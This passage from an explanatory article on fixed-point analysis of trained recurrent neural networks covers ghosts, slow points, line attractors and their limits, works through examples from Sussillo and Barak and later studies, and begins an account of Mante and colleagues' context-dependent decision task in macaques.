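It can take much better steps if it also knows the curvature, which the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) describes:

∂²q/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂Fₖ/∂xⱼ) + Σₖ Fₖ (∂²Fₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)

Sussillo and Barak use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps only the sum of products of first derivatives, AᵀA, so the algorithm needs no derivatives beyond the Jacobian A. The approximation becomes exact as the search approaches a fixed point, because every Fₖ in the neglected sum goes to zero. A full Gauss–Newton step s solves AᵀA s = −AᵀF.

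In the one-bit memory, F at the state (0.2, 0.1) is (0.096, 0), so the network would move away from the saddle and end up at the attractor for +1. A Gauss–Newton step from the same state instead leads to about (−0.018, −0.009), less than a tenth of the original distance from the saddle.

The function q can have many local minima, and each search finds at most one, so the analyst has to repeat the search from many starting states. Sussillo and Barak take these states from the network's trajectories during the task because they want to find the points that influence its normal behavior.

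### Where a linear approximation holds

A search may also end at a state where q is small but not zero. To see when such a state is worth analysing, we can expand the flow around it:

F(x* + δx) = F(x*) + A δx + ½ δx F″ δx + …

Here F″ contains the second derivatives of F. The motion is close to linear when the term A δx outweighs the terms on either side of it:

|A δx| > |F(x*)|

|A δx| > |½ δx F″ δx|

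The condition on F(x*) sets a minimum size for the displacement, and the condition on F″ sets a maximum. At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, so there is no minimum, and the approximation holds for small displacements. At a slow point it holds in a region shaped roughly like a ring. If the speed at x* is too high, the minimum exceeds the maximum and no displacement meets both conditions.

The linear system around a slow point x_s keeps the constant term:

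d(δx)/dt = A δx + F(x_s)

The constant acts like a weak, steady input, which Sussillo and Barak found negligible in the networks they trained. They include slow points because most tasks have a limited length and because noise can make a very slow point impossible to tell apart from a fixed point.

### The ghost of a fixed point

Slow points can appear where a fixed point has recently vanished. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with the system

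dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point x₂ = x₁, so the other equation becomes (x₁ − ½)² = −a. If a = −0.3, there are two fixed points, an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As a rises to zero, they move together and merge at (0.5, 0.5), much as the attractor and saddle of the one-bit memory did under a strong enough input. If a is positive, there are no fixed points.

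At a = 0.3, however, q still has a local minimum, at (0.5, 0.65). Both velocities there are −0.15, so q = ½(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.0225. The Jacobian has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0, with eigenvector (1, 1), and −2, with eigenvector (1, −1). (Sussillo and Barak print the second one as −√2, but a matrix's eigenvalues must add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is −2 here.)

At a minimum of q, the gradient AᵀF is zero, so if F itself is not zero, the Jacobian A must have a zero eigenvalue. In principle the whole Jacobian could vanish, but in a network with many units the condition is much easier to satisfy along a single direction. Sussillo and Barak report that most local minima in RNNs are of this kind.

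Near the ghost, displacements along (1, −1) shrink as e^(−2t), so states quickly gather on a common path. They then drift along it in the direction (−1, −1) at a speed of about 0.21. The two inequalities confirm part of this description. They hold for displacements along (1, −1) with lengths between about 0.11 and 4, but never for displacements along (1, 1), where the linear term is zero. The constant term produces the drift, and the quadratic term speeds it up noticeably within about half a unit of the ghost.

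A state can take a long time to pass through a ghost. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, use the equation dx/dt = μ + x². For a small positive μ it has no fixed point, but the speed falls to μ at x = 0. Integrating the equation shows that a state takes a time of about π/√μ to travel from far left to far right, which is about 31 units if μ = 0.01 and 314 if μ = 0.0001. In a task that lasts 30 units, a state near x = 0 would look stationary if μ = 0.0001.

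Sussillo and Barak call any local minimum with a q above the optimizer's tolerance a ghost. Koch and Nandan's narrower definition also requires that trajectories eventually leave the area and that a small change in the system's parameters would bring back the merged fixed point. They note that states can linger for other reasons, some of which also produce a non-zero minimum of q, so such a minimum only makes a state a candidate for a ghost under their definition.

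### The search, step by step

The whole analysis of a trained network runs as follows:

1. Run the network on its task, record the states it passes through, and draw a random sample of them as starting states.
2. Choose a fixed input. Set brief pulses to zero. If an input stays constant through a trial, keep it at that value, and repeat the search for each value it can take.
3. From each starting state, minimize q while keeping the input and the connections unchanged.
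4. Compare the final q with a tolerance. Accept the endpoint as a fixed point if q is about as small as the optimizer can make it, and label any other local minimum a ghost. To collect slow points, stop each search as soon as q falls below a chosen cutoff.
5. Remove duplicates by treating endpoints that lie very close together as one point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, then its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

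A network's fixed points depend on its input, because each input has its own flow field. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, kept the constant inputs that specified a trial's condition and set all time-varying inputs to zero, including a noisy stream of evidence that the network had to add up. Their fixed points therefore describe how the network would behave if the evidence stopped. The analyst still has to work out how incoming evidence moves the state among those points.

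The eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near a fixed point, so they can't show where the network's state goes after it leaves a saddle point along an unstable direction. To find out, Sussillo and Barak start the network just off the saddle along that direction and let it run. They plot the fixed points and trajectories using the first two or three principal components of the network's activity, which shows how the trajectories connect the fixed points.

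### Discrete steps, tolerances and software

If a network advances in discrete steps, according to a rule hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, u), a fixed point satisfies h* = F(h*, u), and the function to minimize is

q(h) = ½ |h − F(h, u)|²

Near h*, each step multiplies a displacement by the Jacobian of the step rule. If that matrix has a complex eigenvalue μ, the displacement rotates by the angle of μ per step. At 1,000 steps per second, an angle of 0.174 radians corresponds to 0.174 × 1,000 / 2π, or about 28 cycles per second.

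The value of q depends on the step length. If each step moves the network's state by Δt times its continuous flow, q is Δt² times its continuous-time value. With Δt = 0.01, q is 10,000 times smaller, so a tolerance that is strict for one network may be loose for another. It helps to convert q back into a speed, √(2q). A tolerance of 10⁻¹² allows the state to move about 1.4 millionths of a unit per step.

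Researchers choose very different tolerances. Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks. Jamkhandi and colleagues used a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for the memory task with known fixed points and 10⁻⁹ for the monkeys' motor cortex. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a relative criterion. The search began from 1,000 states, and an endpoint counted as a fixed point if its speed was orders of magnitude below the network's normal speeds. This ties the decision to the task, but the analyst must still decide how many orders of magnitude are enough.

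Golub and Sussillo's *FixedPointFinder*, released in 2018, automates the search for fixed points. It first supported networks built with the machine-learning library TensorFlow and now also supports those built with PyTorch, a similar library. The user supplies the starting states, the fixed inputs and any update rule that the library can differentiate automatically, and the toolbox returns the fixed points with their Jacobians. The accompanying example trains a network of 16 LSTM units, which use gates to control what the network keeps, to store three bits. The search finds eight attractors with saddles between them.

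Other toolboxes, including rnntoolkit and canns, have a similar design. By default, both use a tolerance of 10⁻¹² for q, treat fixed points within 10⁻³ of each other as duplicates, and discard endpoints that lie far from all the starting states. A far-off fixed point may be real, but the network probably never comes near it. In rnntoolkit, a search also ends when q has almost stopped decreasing or after 5,000 iterations, so it can return endpoints with q well above the tolerance. These might be ghosts or the results of unfinished searches.

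### Three bits of memory

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three trained networks. The first was the 1,000-unit network that stored three bits. At random times, one of its three inputs delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to show the sign of the latest pulse on that input, regardless of the other two. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so this also changed its dynamics.

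The researchers drove the network through every change of a single bit and picked 600 states from these trajectories. They then set the inputs to zero and searched for a fixed point from each state. The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were the attractors that held the memories, and 16 were the saddles between neighbouring memories, each with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Trajectories that began next to them led to three different memories.

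For comparison, the simplest design for the task is three separate copies of the one-bit memory. Each copy has two attractors and a saddle, so together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. If we arrange these on a cube, the eight corners are attractors, the middles of the 12 edges are saddles with one unstable direction, the middles of the six faces have two unstable directions, and the centre of the cube has three. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) gives the general rule for a small network designed for this purpose. With k neurons, it can have up to 3^k fixed points, of which 2^k are attractors, one is a repeller and the rest are saddles.

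The trained network's total of 26 fixed points is close to the cube's 27, but the mix of types differs. The network had 16 saddles with one unstable direction where the cube has 12, so some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The search found no points with two or three unstable directions. Later networks came closer to the cube. Maheswaranathan and colleagues show a representative one with eight attractors and saddles that have one, two or three unstable directions. The task remains a standard test case, for example in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026).

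The attractors are not very surprising, since a network that holds eight memories indefinitely needs eight stable states. The saddles are more informative because they show how the network switches between memories and how strong a pulse must be to cause a switch. Only running the network forwards would have revealed the eight memories but not the boundaries between them.

### Oscillations far from any fixed point

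Sussillo and Barak tested fixed-point analysis on a network whose activity never stops, a case where fixed points seem less promising. They trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second. A constant input set the frequency. One cycle took about 63 seconds at the lowest frequency and about 10 at the highest.

Here the input had to stay on during the search because the fixed points did not exist without it. For each of the 51 inputs, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state followed. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point outside the loop. Every central point had exactly two unstable directions, which belonged to a pair of complex eigenvalues. Their imaginary part is the speed of rotation, and it closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

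A linear system with these eigenvalues would spiral outwards forever, but the network settles into a limit cycle, presumably because the units' S-curves flatten at high activation. The cycle stays far from the fixed point at its centre, so a linear approximation there would not necessarily predict the cycle's frequency. Sussillo and Barak checked this by comparing the terms of the expansion. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term, so the linear part of the flow still dominated at that distance.

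Researchers still use this method to explain rhythms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit networks to switch between four frequency bands after a 0.1-second pulse. Since the input was zero for the rest of each interval, all four rhythms had to come from a single flow field. In one network, they examined the two fastest bands, which relied largely on the same neurons. They started the fixed-point search from the average activity during each rhythm and accepted endpoints where the squared difference between successive states was below 10⁻¹⁰.

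The search found a separate fixed point for each rhythm. Both were unstable along a single rotating pair of directions:

| Rhythm | Frequency predicted from the eigenvalue | Frequency of the running network |
|---|---|---|
| Beta (14–29 Hz) | 27.7 Hz | 26.6 Hz |
| Gamma (30–50 Hz) | 34.4 Hz | 32.0 Hz |

The predictions are within 8% of the observed frequencies and err in the same direction. This is close enough to support the explanation that a pulse moves the average activity of the whole network close to a different fixed point. But the evidence comes from one of 20 trained networks, chosen because its two rhythms shared so many neurons. Yamaguti and Nakamura found different mechanisms for other pairs of rhythms and in other training runs.

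### A sheet of slow points

The third network had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. The pulses had values between −1 and 1 and came 5 to 30 seconds apart, and a separate input signalled when one had arrived. The network has to store both of the last two values, because their average isn't enough to compute the next output. Suppose the pulses are 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4. The correct output is 0.4 after the second pulse and 0.1 after the third. To compute 0.1, the network needs the value 0.6, which it can't recover from 0.4. At each new pulse, it also has to move the newer stored number into the place of the older one.

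An engineer might build this memory from a plane attractor, a two-dimensional set of fixed points with one dimension for each number. The trained 100-unit network approximated one with slow points that formed a curved, two-dimensional sheet. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were approximately zero, and activity along the other 98 directions decayed quickly. A state away from the sheet therefore fell back onto it and then hardly moved.

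The search also found two points with q of about 10⁻²¹, which Sussillo and Barak treat as fixed points, though they acknowledge that these might be ghosts. One attracted states along the sheet in both directions, and the other was a saddle. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds without pulses, its state drifted slowly along the sheet, and these two points organised the drift. The network would therefore eventually lose the two numbers it was storing. However, the task never required it to hold them for more than 30 seconds, and its mean squared error was only about 10⁻⁷. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have returned two isolated points and missed the sheet that holds the memory.

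To test whether the sheet is enough to explain the computation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one at each of 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. At every time step, they found the slow point nearest to the current state and updated the state using the linear system at that point. The cutoff on q was a compromise, because a stricter one would have made each linear system more accurate but left parts of the sheet uncovered.

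They ran the full network during each one-second pulse, then ran the patchwork of linear pieces for 20 seconds and compared the two numbers it held with those in the full network. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the number from the new pulse and 0.074 for the number that had to move into the older place, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. The patchwork therefore stored the new value well but transferred the old one only roughly. Because the full network handled the pulses, the comparison tests only how the state settles after each pulse.

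Sussillo and Barak also tested whether a sheet of slow points could exist only in a carefully trained network. They added random noise to the recurrent connections, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and made 50 altered networks at each level. The main effect was that the output drifted between pulses. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average, though far above the original 10⁻⁷. In an altered network at this level, the search found the sheet in about the same place, but q was higher everywhere on it, and one fixed point now lay off the sheet. The method could thus still identify a badly degraded memory, which is encouraging for finding similar structures in the brain, where connections are unlikely to be exact.

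## When does fixed-point analysis mislead or miss the mechanism?

Even 2,000 linear systems only roughly reproduced how the pulse-averaging network moved its older value. With just a few, the approximation can fail completely.

### Linear approximations are local

Vyas and colleagues illustrate this failure with the Duffing oscillator. Without friction, its equations are

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − x³

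The system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x − x³ has fixed points at x = −1, 0 and 1, all with y = 0. The middle one is a saddle, and the linear approximations at the other two oscillate with a period of about 4.4 units of time. If the state starts at rest at x = 1.1, it swings to about 0.89 and back, close to the 0.9 that the linear approximation at x = 1 predicts. If it starts at rest at 1.5, the same approximation predicts a turn at 0.5, but the state continues past the saddle to −1.5 before turning. It loops around all three fixed points with a period of about 9.2, and none of the three linear approximations describes that loop.

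An analyst who combines several linear systems must also decide which one to use at each state. The usual choice is the one for the nearest fixed point, but it isn't guaranteed to be the right one. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo found that when they ran the linear systems forward for many steps, errors built up until the trajectories diverged. To test the standard method, they had to restart it from the network's true state at every step.

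Their remedy is to train the network together with a second, piecewise linear system. At each step, a small auxiliary network uses the second system's state to choose an expansion point. The second system then takes a linear step, using the main network's Jacobians at that point. Training penalises the task errors of both systems, the distance between their states, and how fast the main network's state would change at the expansion point. The last penalty pushes the expansion points towards fixed points. On the three-bit memory task, the second system followed the main network more closely over whole trials than the standard method did over single steps.

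However, the joint training changed the memory network, which now had eight fixed points. Most had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, so activity along the corresponding directions barely decayed. The fixed points also changed when Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. For this task, the method therefore explains a network that training has made easier to explain and that may work differently from the original. The fixed points changed much less in two other cases. One was a model of 202 neurons recorded in a reaching monkey, where a single linear system described every time step of every trial.

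### Fixed points that the search never reaches

A search that starts from states the network visits can miss fixed points, so claiming that a network has no third attractor, for example, requires more evidence than the search alone. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025) note in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* that even the location of the fixed points is unknown for large chaotic networks.

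Exact methods exist for networks whose units are piecewise linear. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks with the step rule

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(zₜ₋₁, 0) + h

where A is diagonal, W contains the connections between units and h is constant. Once we know which units are positive, the rule is linear. With M units there are 2^M combinations of signs, each of which defines a region of state space. Solving the linear equations for a region normally gives one candidate for a fixed point. The candidate is genuine if it lies in that region and "virtual" if it lies elsewhere.

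Take two units that inhibit each other:

z₁ → 0.5 z₁ − max(z₂, 0) + 1

z₂ → 0.5 z₂ − max(z₁, 0) + 1

If we assume both units are negative, the equations give (2, 2), where both are positive, so this candidate is virtual. Since it lies in the region where both are positive, we can try that region next. There the equations give (2/3, 2/3), which is a genuine fixed point and a saddle. The other two regions contain attractors at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so this network is another one-bit memory.

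The algorithm, SCYFI, works the same way. It starts in a random region and solves the equations. If the candidate solution is virtual, it moves to the region where that candidate lies. After a success or too many failures, it starts again elsewhere. It can also find cycles of k steps by choosing k regions at once. An exhaustive search would have to check about 2^(Mk) combinations, but in tests on two-unit networks the number SCYFI had to try grew linearly with k.

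The method computes the exact location of each fixed point it finds, but it can miss some. With enough restarts it will almost surely find them all, but the analyst can't tell in advance how many are enough. Eisenmann and colleagues could prove stronger results about its speed only under certain conditions on the weights. The method also finds cycles, which a search for fixed points alone would miss. In a network they fitted to the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron, for example, spiking corresponded to a stable cycle of 39 steps.

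A follow-up by Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, traces the borders between attractors. Near a saddle, the set of states that flow into it is flat, and the Jacobian gives its directions. The algorithm samples points on this set, runs them backward into neighbouring regions and fits the next piece there. The network's steps must be reversible, so training includes a penalty that encourages this.

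For networks with smooth units, *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) proposes finding fixed points by following a curve through state space. The curve is a directional fiber, the set of states where the flow is zero or points along one chosen direction, forwards or backwards. This imposes N − 1 conditions in N dimensions, which normally leaves a curve, and every fixed point lies on it. In the one-bit memory from the first section, the fiber for the direction (1, 0) is the line x₂ = x₁/2, and following it from end to end passes through all three fixed points. For the direction (1, −2), however, the fiber breaks into three separate pieces with one fixed point on each, so following only one piece would miss the other two fixed points.

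### How slow is slow enough?

A suitable cutoff for slow points depends on how long the task lasts. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which analyses networks that classify users' requests, accepts points with q below 10⁻⁸. With the usual definition of q, a state at this cutoff could drift by 0.014 in 100 steps and by 1.4 in 10,000.

For part of its analysis, *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) starts from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods and keeps the 100 slowest of the resulting points. This ranking is reasonable for comparing networks, but it yields 100 "slow" points in any network, including one that can't hold a memory.

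No speed cutoff can establish that a point is fixed. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) notes that numerically minimizing the speed can't separate fixed points from slow ones without additional mathematical analysis, and that running the network for longer can't either. For a memory, it is usually more useful to compare how far the state drifts during a trial with the distance between two values that the network must tell apart.

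Slow points also differ in how they affect nearby states. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) distinguishes ghosts from slow points whose Jacobians can have positive eigenvalues. Near these slow points, a small disturbance can grow even though a state at the point hardly moves.

### Cycles, transients and changing inputs

The eigenvalues at the centre of an oscillation needn't match its frequency. Suppose that a state at distance r from a fixed point, and at angle θ around it, obeys

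dr/dt = r − r³

dθ/dt = 1 + r²

The eigenvalues at the fixed point are 1 ± i, which predicts a rotation of one radian per unit of time. But the state settles on a limit cycle at r = 1, where it rotates twice as fast. The close match between predicted and actual frequencies in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network therefore can't be assumed for other networks and has to be checked in each one.

A second difficulty is that the output may depend on how the units' oscillations combine, which a list of eigenvalues would not reveal. In the networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura, the output was the average of all firing rates. During some switches, neurons kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled in the average and others no longer did.

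A displacement from a fixed point can also grow briefly even when the eigenvalues show that it will eventually shrink. For example, if the Jacobian of a step rule has rows (0.1, 3) and (0, 0.1), both eigenvalues are 0.1, but the displacement (0, 1) becomes (3, 0.1) after one step and (0.6, 0.01) after two. Matrices like this are called non-normal, and their eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. If the network produces its answer during the growth, analyzing only where the state settles will miss the computation. The largest singular value of the Jacobian, the greatest factor by which one step can stretch a displacement, shows whether such growth is possible.

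Changing inputs raise a different problem because they move the fixed points. Suppose dx/dt = −k(x − u), where the input u rises at a steady speed v. At every moment there is one attractor, at x = u, but the state ends up trailing it by v/k. Hannagan found a similar lag in the Continuous Thought Machine, where the state was about seven times closer to the previous step's fixed point than to the current one. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* divides the analysis of networks with changing inputs into finding fixed points for constant input, linearizing around them, and working out how changing inputs alter the dynamics. Like much of this research, it concentrates on finding fixed points, but in a network that reads a sequence, the effects of changing inputs may be much of the mechanism.

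### Do line attractors survive small changes?

Since a line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero, almost any change to the weights destroys it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

If w = 1, every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it. The difference between the two units, d = x₁ − x₂, can therefore store a continuous quantity.

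If w = 1.01, subtracting one equation from the other gives dd/dt = 0.01 d while both units are active. A saddle in the middle and an attractor at each end replace the line of fixed points, so the network eventually keeps only the sign of d. If w = 0.99, there is a single attractor in the middle, and the network eventually loses d altogether. The networks with w = 0.99, 1 and 1.01 are therefore three different systems when described by their fixed points.

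They behave almost alike over a short task. With w = 1.01, d grows by about a tenth in ten units of time and takes 69 units to double. States away from the line still return to it quickly, at a rate of about 2. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that, in general, if a continuous attractor is bounded and attracts nearby states strongly enough, a small smooth change to the flow leaves a slow manifold close to it. This manifold is a line, ring or surface of the same shape as the attractor, but states drift slowly along it instead of standing still. After a time t, the average error of the stored value is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold.

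The idea was tested on several types of trained network, with 64 to 256 units, that had to remember an angle. The networks stored it on a slow ring, most often one with alternating attractors and saddles. The memory error stayed within the bound at the end of the 256-step training period. Networks that performed equally well at that point could perform very differently later, because their states drifted to different numbers of attractors. The number of fixed points is therefore a good guide to what happens if the task goes on for too long, but not to how such a network performs it.

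The layout on the ring also depends on the type of network. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) finds alternating attractors and saddles in two standard gated architectures, but frequent limit cycles and nearly neutral fixed points in networks with divisive normalization.

This reply supports the line attractor as an approximation. It doesn't show that every memory for a continuous quantity is close to a line attractor, because the theorem covers only small changes. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) proposes an alternative based on oscillations. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks' linear outputs may have excluded such solutions. Their training also included noise, which favours manifolds that attract nearby states.

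### A line attractor derived from one stable fixed point

Earlier researchers interpreted the slow points of a well-known network, trained to judge one of two inputs according to context, as a line attractor. In the 2025 preprint *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause, Mante and Haller instead derive the apparent line from a single stable fixed point.

A system with two variables shows how this can happen:

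dx/dt = −0.03 x

dy/dt = x² − y

The only fixed point is the origin, an attractor with eigenvalues −0.03 and −1. States move quickly towards the curve y ≈ 1.06x² and then slowly along it to the origin, with x halving every 23 units of time. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the speed on this curve is at most about 0.07. A search that accepts speeds up to 0.1 would therefore return points all along this stretch, and in a short task these points would look like a line attractor.

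The curve is the system's slowest spectral submanifold. It is invariant, meaning that states on it stay on it, and at the fixed point it runs along the direction of slowest decay. Adding any multiple of |x|^33.3 to 1.06x² gives another curve with these properties, but only 1.06x² itself is smooth to every order. Unlike the linear approximation, a spectral submanifold can extend far from the fixed point and contain other fixed points or limit cycles. Marraffa and colleagues fit the submanifold and a polynomial equation for the motion along it to simulated trajectories. For a sine-wave network, this gave a limit cycle at 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network.

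Each input to the decision network was held constant. With no sensory evidence, states near the starting point fell onto a curve, the slowest submanifold of a stable fixed point, and moved slowly along it towards that point. The reported slow points lie on this curve. With evidence, an unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones, one for each choice. Once the initial transients had decayed, a fifth-degree polynomial in one variable reproduced the motion of all 100 units.

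In the line-attractor account, the input produces a choice by pushing the state along the line. Marraffa and colleagues instead argue that the input shifts the unstable fixed point, so that the starting state lies on the correct side of it. In one of their cases, the input's direct push along the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network still reached the right one.

Both accounts agree that the state moves along a single slow curve. They differ most clearly after the evidence stops, when the accumulated total stays put on a line attractor but decays near a single stable fixed point. If the decay takes much longer than a trial, the line attractor is still a good approximation of this behavior. The analysis also replaces noisy evidence with its average, which may hide how the network adds up fluctuating evidence. It covers only one trained network, so it doesn't establish that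 others use the same arrangement.

The method needs at least one fixed point to start from, so a search is still necessary. That point must also be hyperbolic, which excludes an exact line attractor. In a second network, whose task was to store an angle, Marraffa and colleagues found that the apparent ring attractor consisted of one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. This is the simplest of the alternating rings that Ságodi and colleagues describe, and almost every angle stored in it would eventually drift to the same value.

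### Controls

A fixed-point analysis is easier to judge if it reports:

- where the starting states came from, and whether further searches, including some from outside the task's trajectories, still turned up new points;
- the final speeds, the results for several cutoffs, and the distance that a slow point would drift during a trial;
- how far the linear systems stray from the network over a whole trial, as well as over one step;
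- the largest singular values along with the eigenvalues;
- whether the same structure appears when training starts from other random weights.

A fixed-point analysis of a trained network should also cover an untrained one, since some structure comes from the architecture. Hannagan compared the trained Continuous Thought Machine with an untrained one and with one that combined trained image processing with random recurrent weights. All the fixed points were attractors in all three networks, so training had not created the attraction.

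Training appears to have weakened attraction to the fixed points when the trained network is compared with the untrained one, but to have strengthened it when the comparison is with a network that received the same image features and had random recurrent weights. The median of the largest eigenvalue magnitude at a fixed point was 0.15 in the trained network, 0.05 in the untrained one and 0.24 in the one with random recurrent weights. The second comparison is fairer because only the recurrent part differs. In that comparison, training also raised the ratio of the largest singular value to the largest eigenvalue magnitude from about 7 to about 23, so short-lived growth is a better candidate than attraction for something the network learned.

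## How did fixed-point analysis explain decisions that depend on context?

The decision network whose line attractor Marraffa and colleagues questioned performs a task that researchers first gave to monkeys. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) is about how one kind of evidence can guide a choice while another kind, visible at the same moment, has almost no effect. A common answer was early selection, in which the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in goals and rules, sends signals that weaken the irrelevant evidence in sensory areas, so that little of it reaches the neurons that make the decision.

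### The task and the recordings

Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of moving red and green dots for 0.75 seconds. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and one colour was more common than the other. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated the context, meaning whether the monkey had to judge motion or colour. After a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, the monkey answered with a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to one of two targets. The correct target was the one in the direction of motion in the motion context, and the one matching the more common dot colour in the colour context. The red and green targets swapped sides at random between trials, so choosing red sometimes required a saccade to the left and sometimes to the right.

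Motion and colour each had three strengths, which for monkey A averaged 5, 15 and 50% for motion and 6, 18 and 50% for colour. The two varied independently, so they favoured different targets on many trials. Over 163,187 trials with monkey A and 123,550 with monkey F, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant evidence and only weakly on the irrelevant evidence.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and produce saccades. They pooled 388 single-unit responses, each from one isolated neuron, with 1,014 multi-unit responses, each from a few neurons near the electrode. Most units were recorded in separate sessions. The researchers averaged each unit's rate over all trials of one type, then listed the averages together as a population state. The resulting trajectories describe typical trials. They can't show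 whether the state moved smoothly on any single trial, because sudden jumps at different times would also produce a smooth average.

### Neurons that respond to everything at once

Single units were hard to interpret because a typical one changed its firing rate with the upcoming choice, the motion, the colour and the context, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Some units responded to only one variable, but they did not form a separate group. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes linear mixing, in which a neuron's response to a combination of variables is the sum of its responses to each, from nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

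The distinction matters because the task itself requires an interaction. Let m and c be +1 or −1 according to which target the motion and the colour favour, and let k be +1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. The correct choice is

½(m + c) + ½k(m − c)

which equals m if k = 1 and c if k = −1. No weighted sum of m, c and k can produce the products km and kc. If neurons only mixed these three variables linearly, the decision would still have to be made somewhere else.

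Nonlinear mixing could supply the products. The review *Neural population coding* explains that this mixing spreads the population's responses over more dimensions, so a downstream area can extract many different answers with weighted sums. It is less clear how much the brain relies on this. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either area, and *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell as macaques learned a single task. Mante and colleagues looked for the interaction in how the population's state changes over time.

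### Separating the mixed signals

To do this, they needed directions in state space that corresponded to the task variables. Principal component analysis alone doesn't provide them, because it ranks directions by variance whatever the cause, and in these recordings the components were as mixed as the neurons. The researchers therefore developed targeted dimensionality reduction:

1. For each unit, fit the firing rate as a linear function of choice, motion, colour and context. Each coefficient measures how strongly the rate depends on one variable.
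2. Collect all the units' coefficients for one variable in a list. It has one entry per unit, so it defines a direction in state space.
3. Find the principal components of the average responses, and keep only the part of each direction that lies within the first 12. This removes much of the noise.
4. Make the directions orthogonal. Keep the choice direction, remove from the motion direction any part that lies along it, and treat colour and context in the same way.

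A two-unit example illustrates the last step. Suppose a choice signal C and a motion signal M change the first unit's rate by C + 3M and the second's by C + M. The choice direction is (1, 1) and the motion direction is (3, 1). The part of (3, 1) that lies along (1, 1) is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1) as the new motion axis. Projecting the two rate changes onto this axis gives their difference, 2M, which contains no choice signal. The procedure leaves the choice axis unchanged, so projecting onto it gives their sum, 2C + 4M, which still contains both signals.

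The resulting trajectories were reliable. When the researchers split the trials randomly in half, the trajectories from one half explained 94% of the variance in those from the other. They had estimated each axis at a single time, which could have missed changes in the code for motion during the trial, but axes re-estimated at every moment captured similar amounts of variance. Others have since used the method elsewhere in the cortex. For example, *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices in memory-guided sensorimotor* used it to compare visual, parietal and frontal motor areas.

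### Four findings about the trajectories

While the dots were visible, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two targets. We would expect this if the population were adding up evidence. The choice axis was the same in both contexts.

As the state moved along the choice axis, motion and colour also pushed it sideways, along their own axes, so its trajectories formed arcs. Stronger evidence produced a larger arc, and evidence for the other target produced an arc in the opposite direction. By the time the dots disappeared, the state had returned close to the choice axis but kept its position along it. Mante and colleagues therefore interpret the sideways displacement as momentary evidence and the position along the choice axis as the accumulated total.

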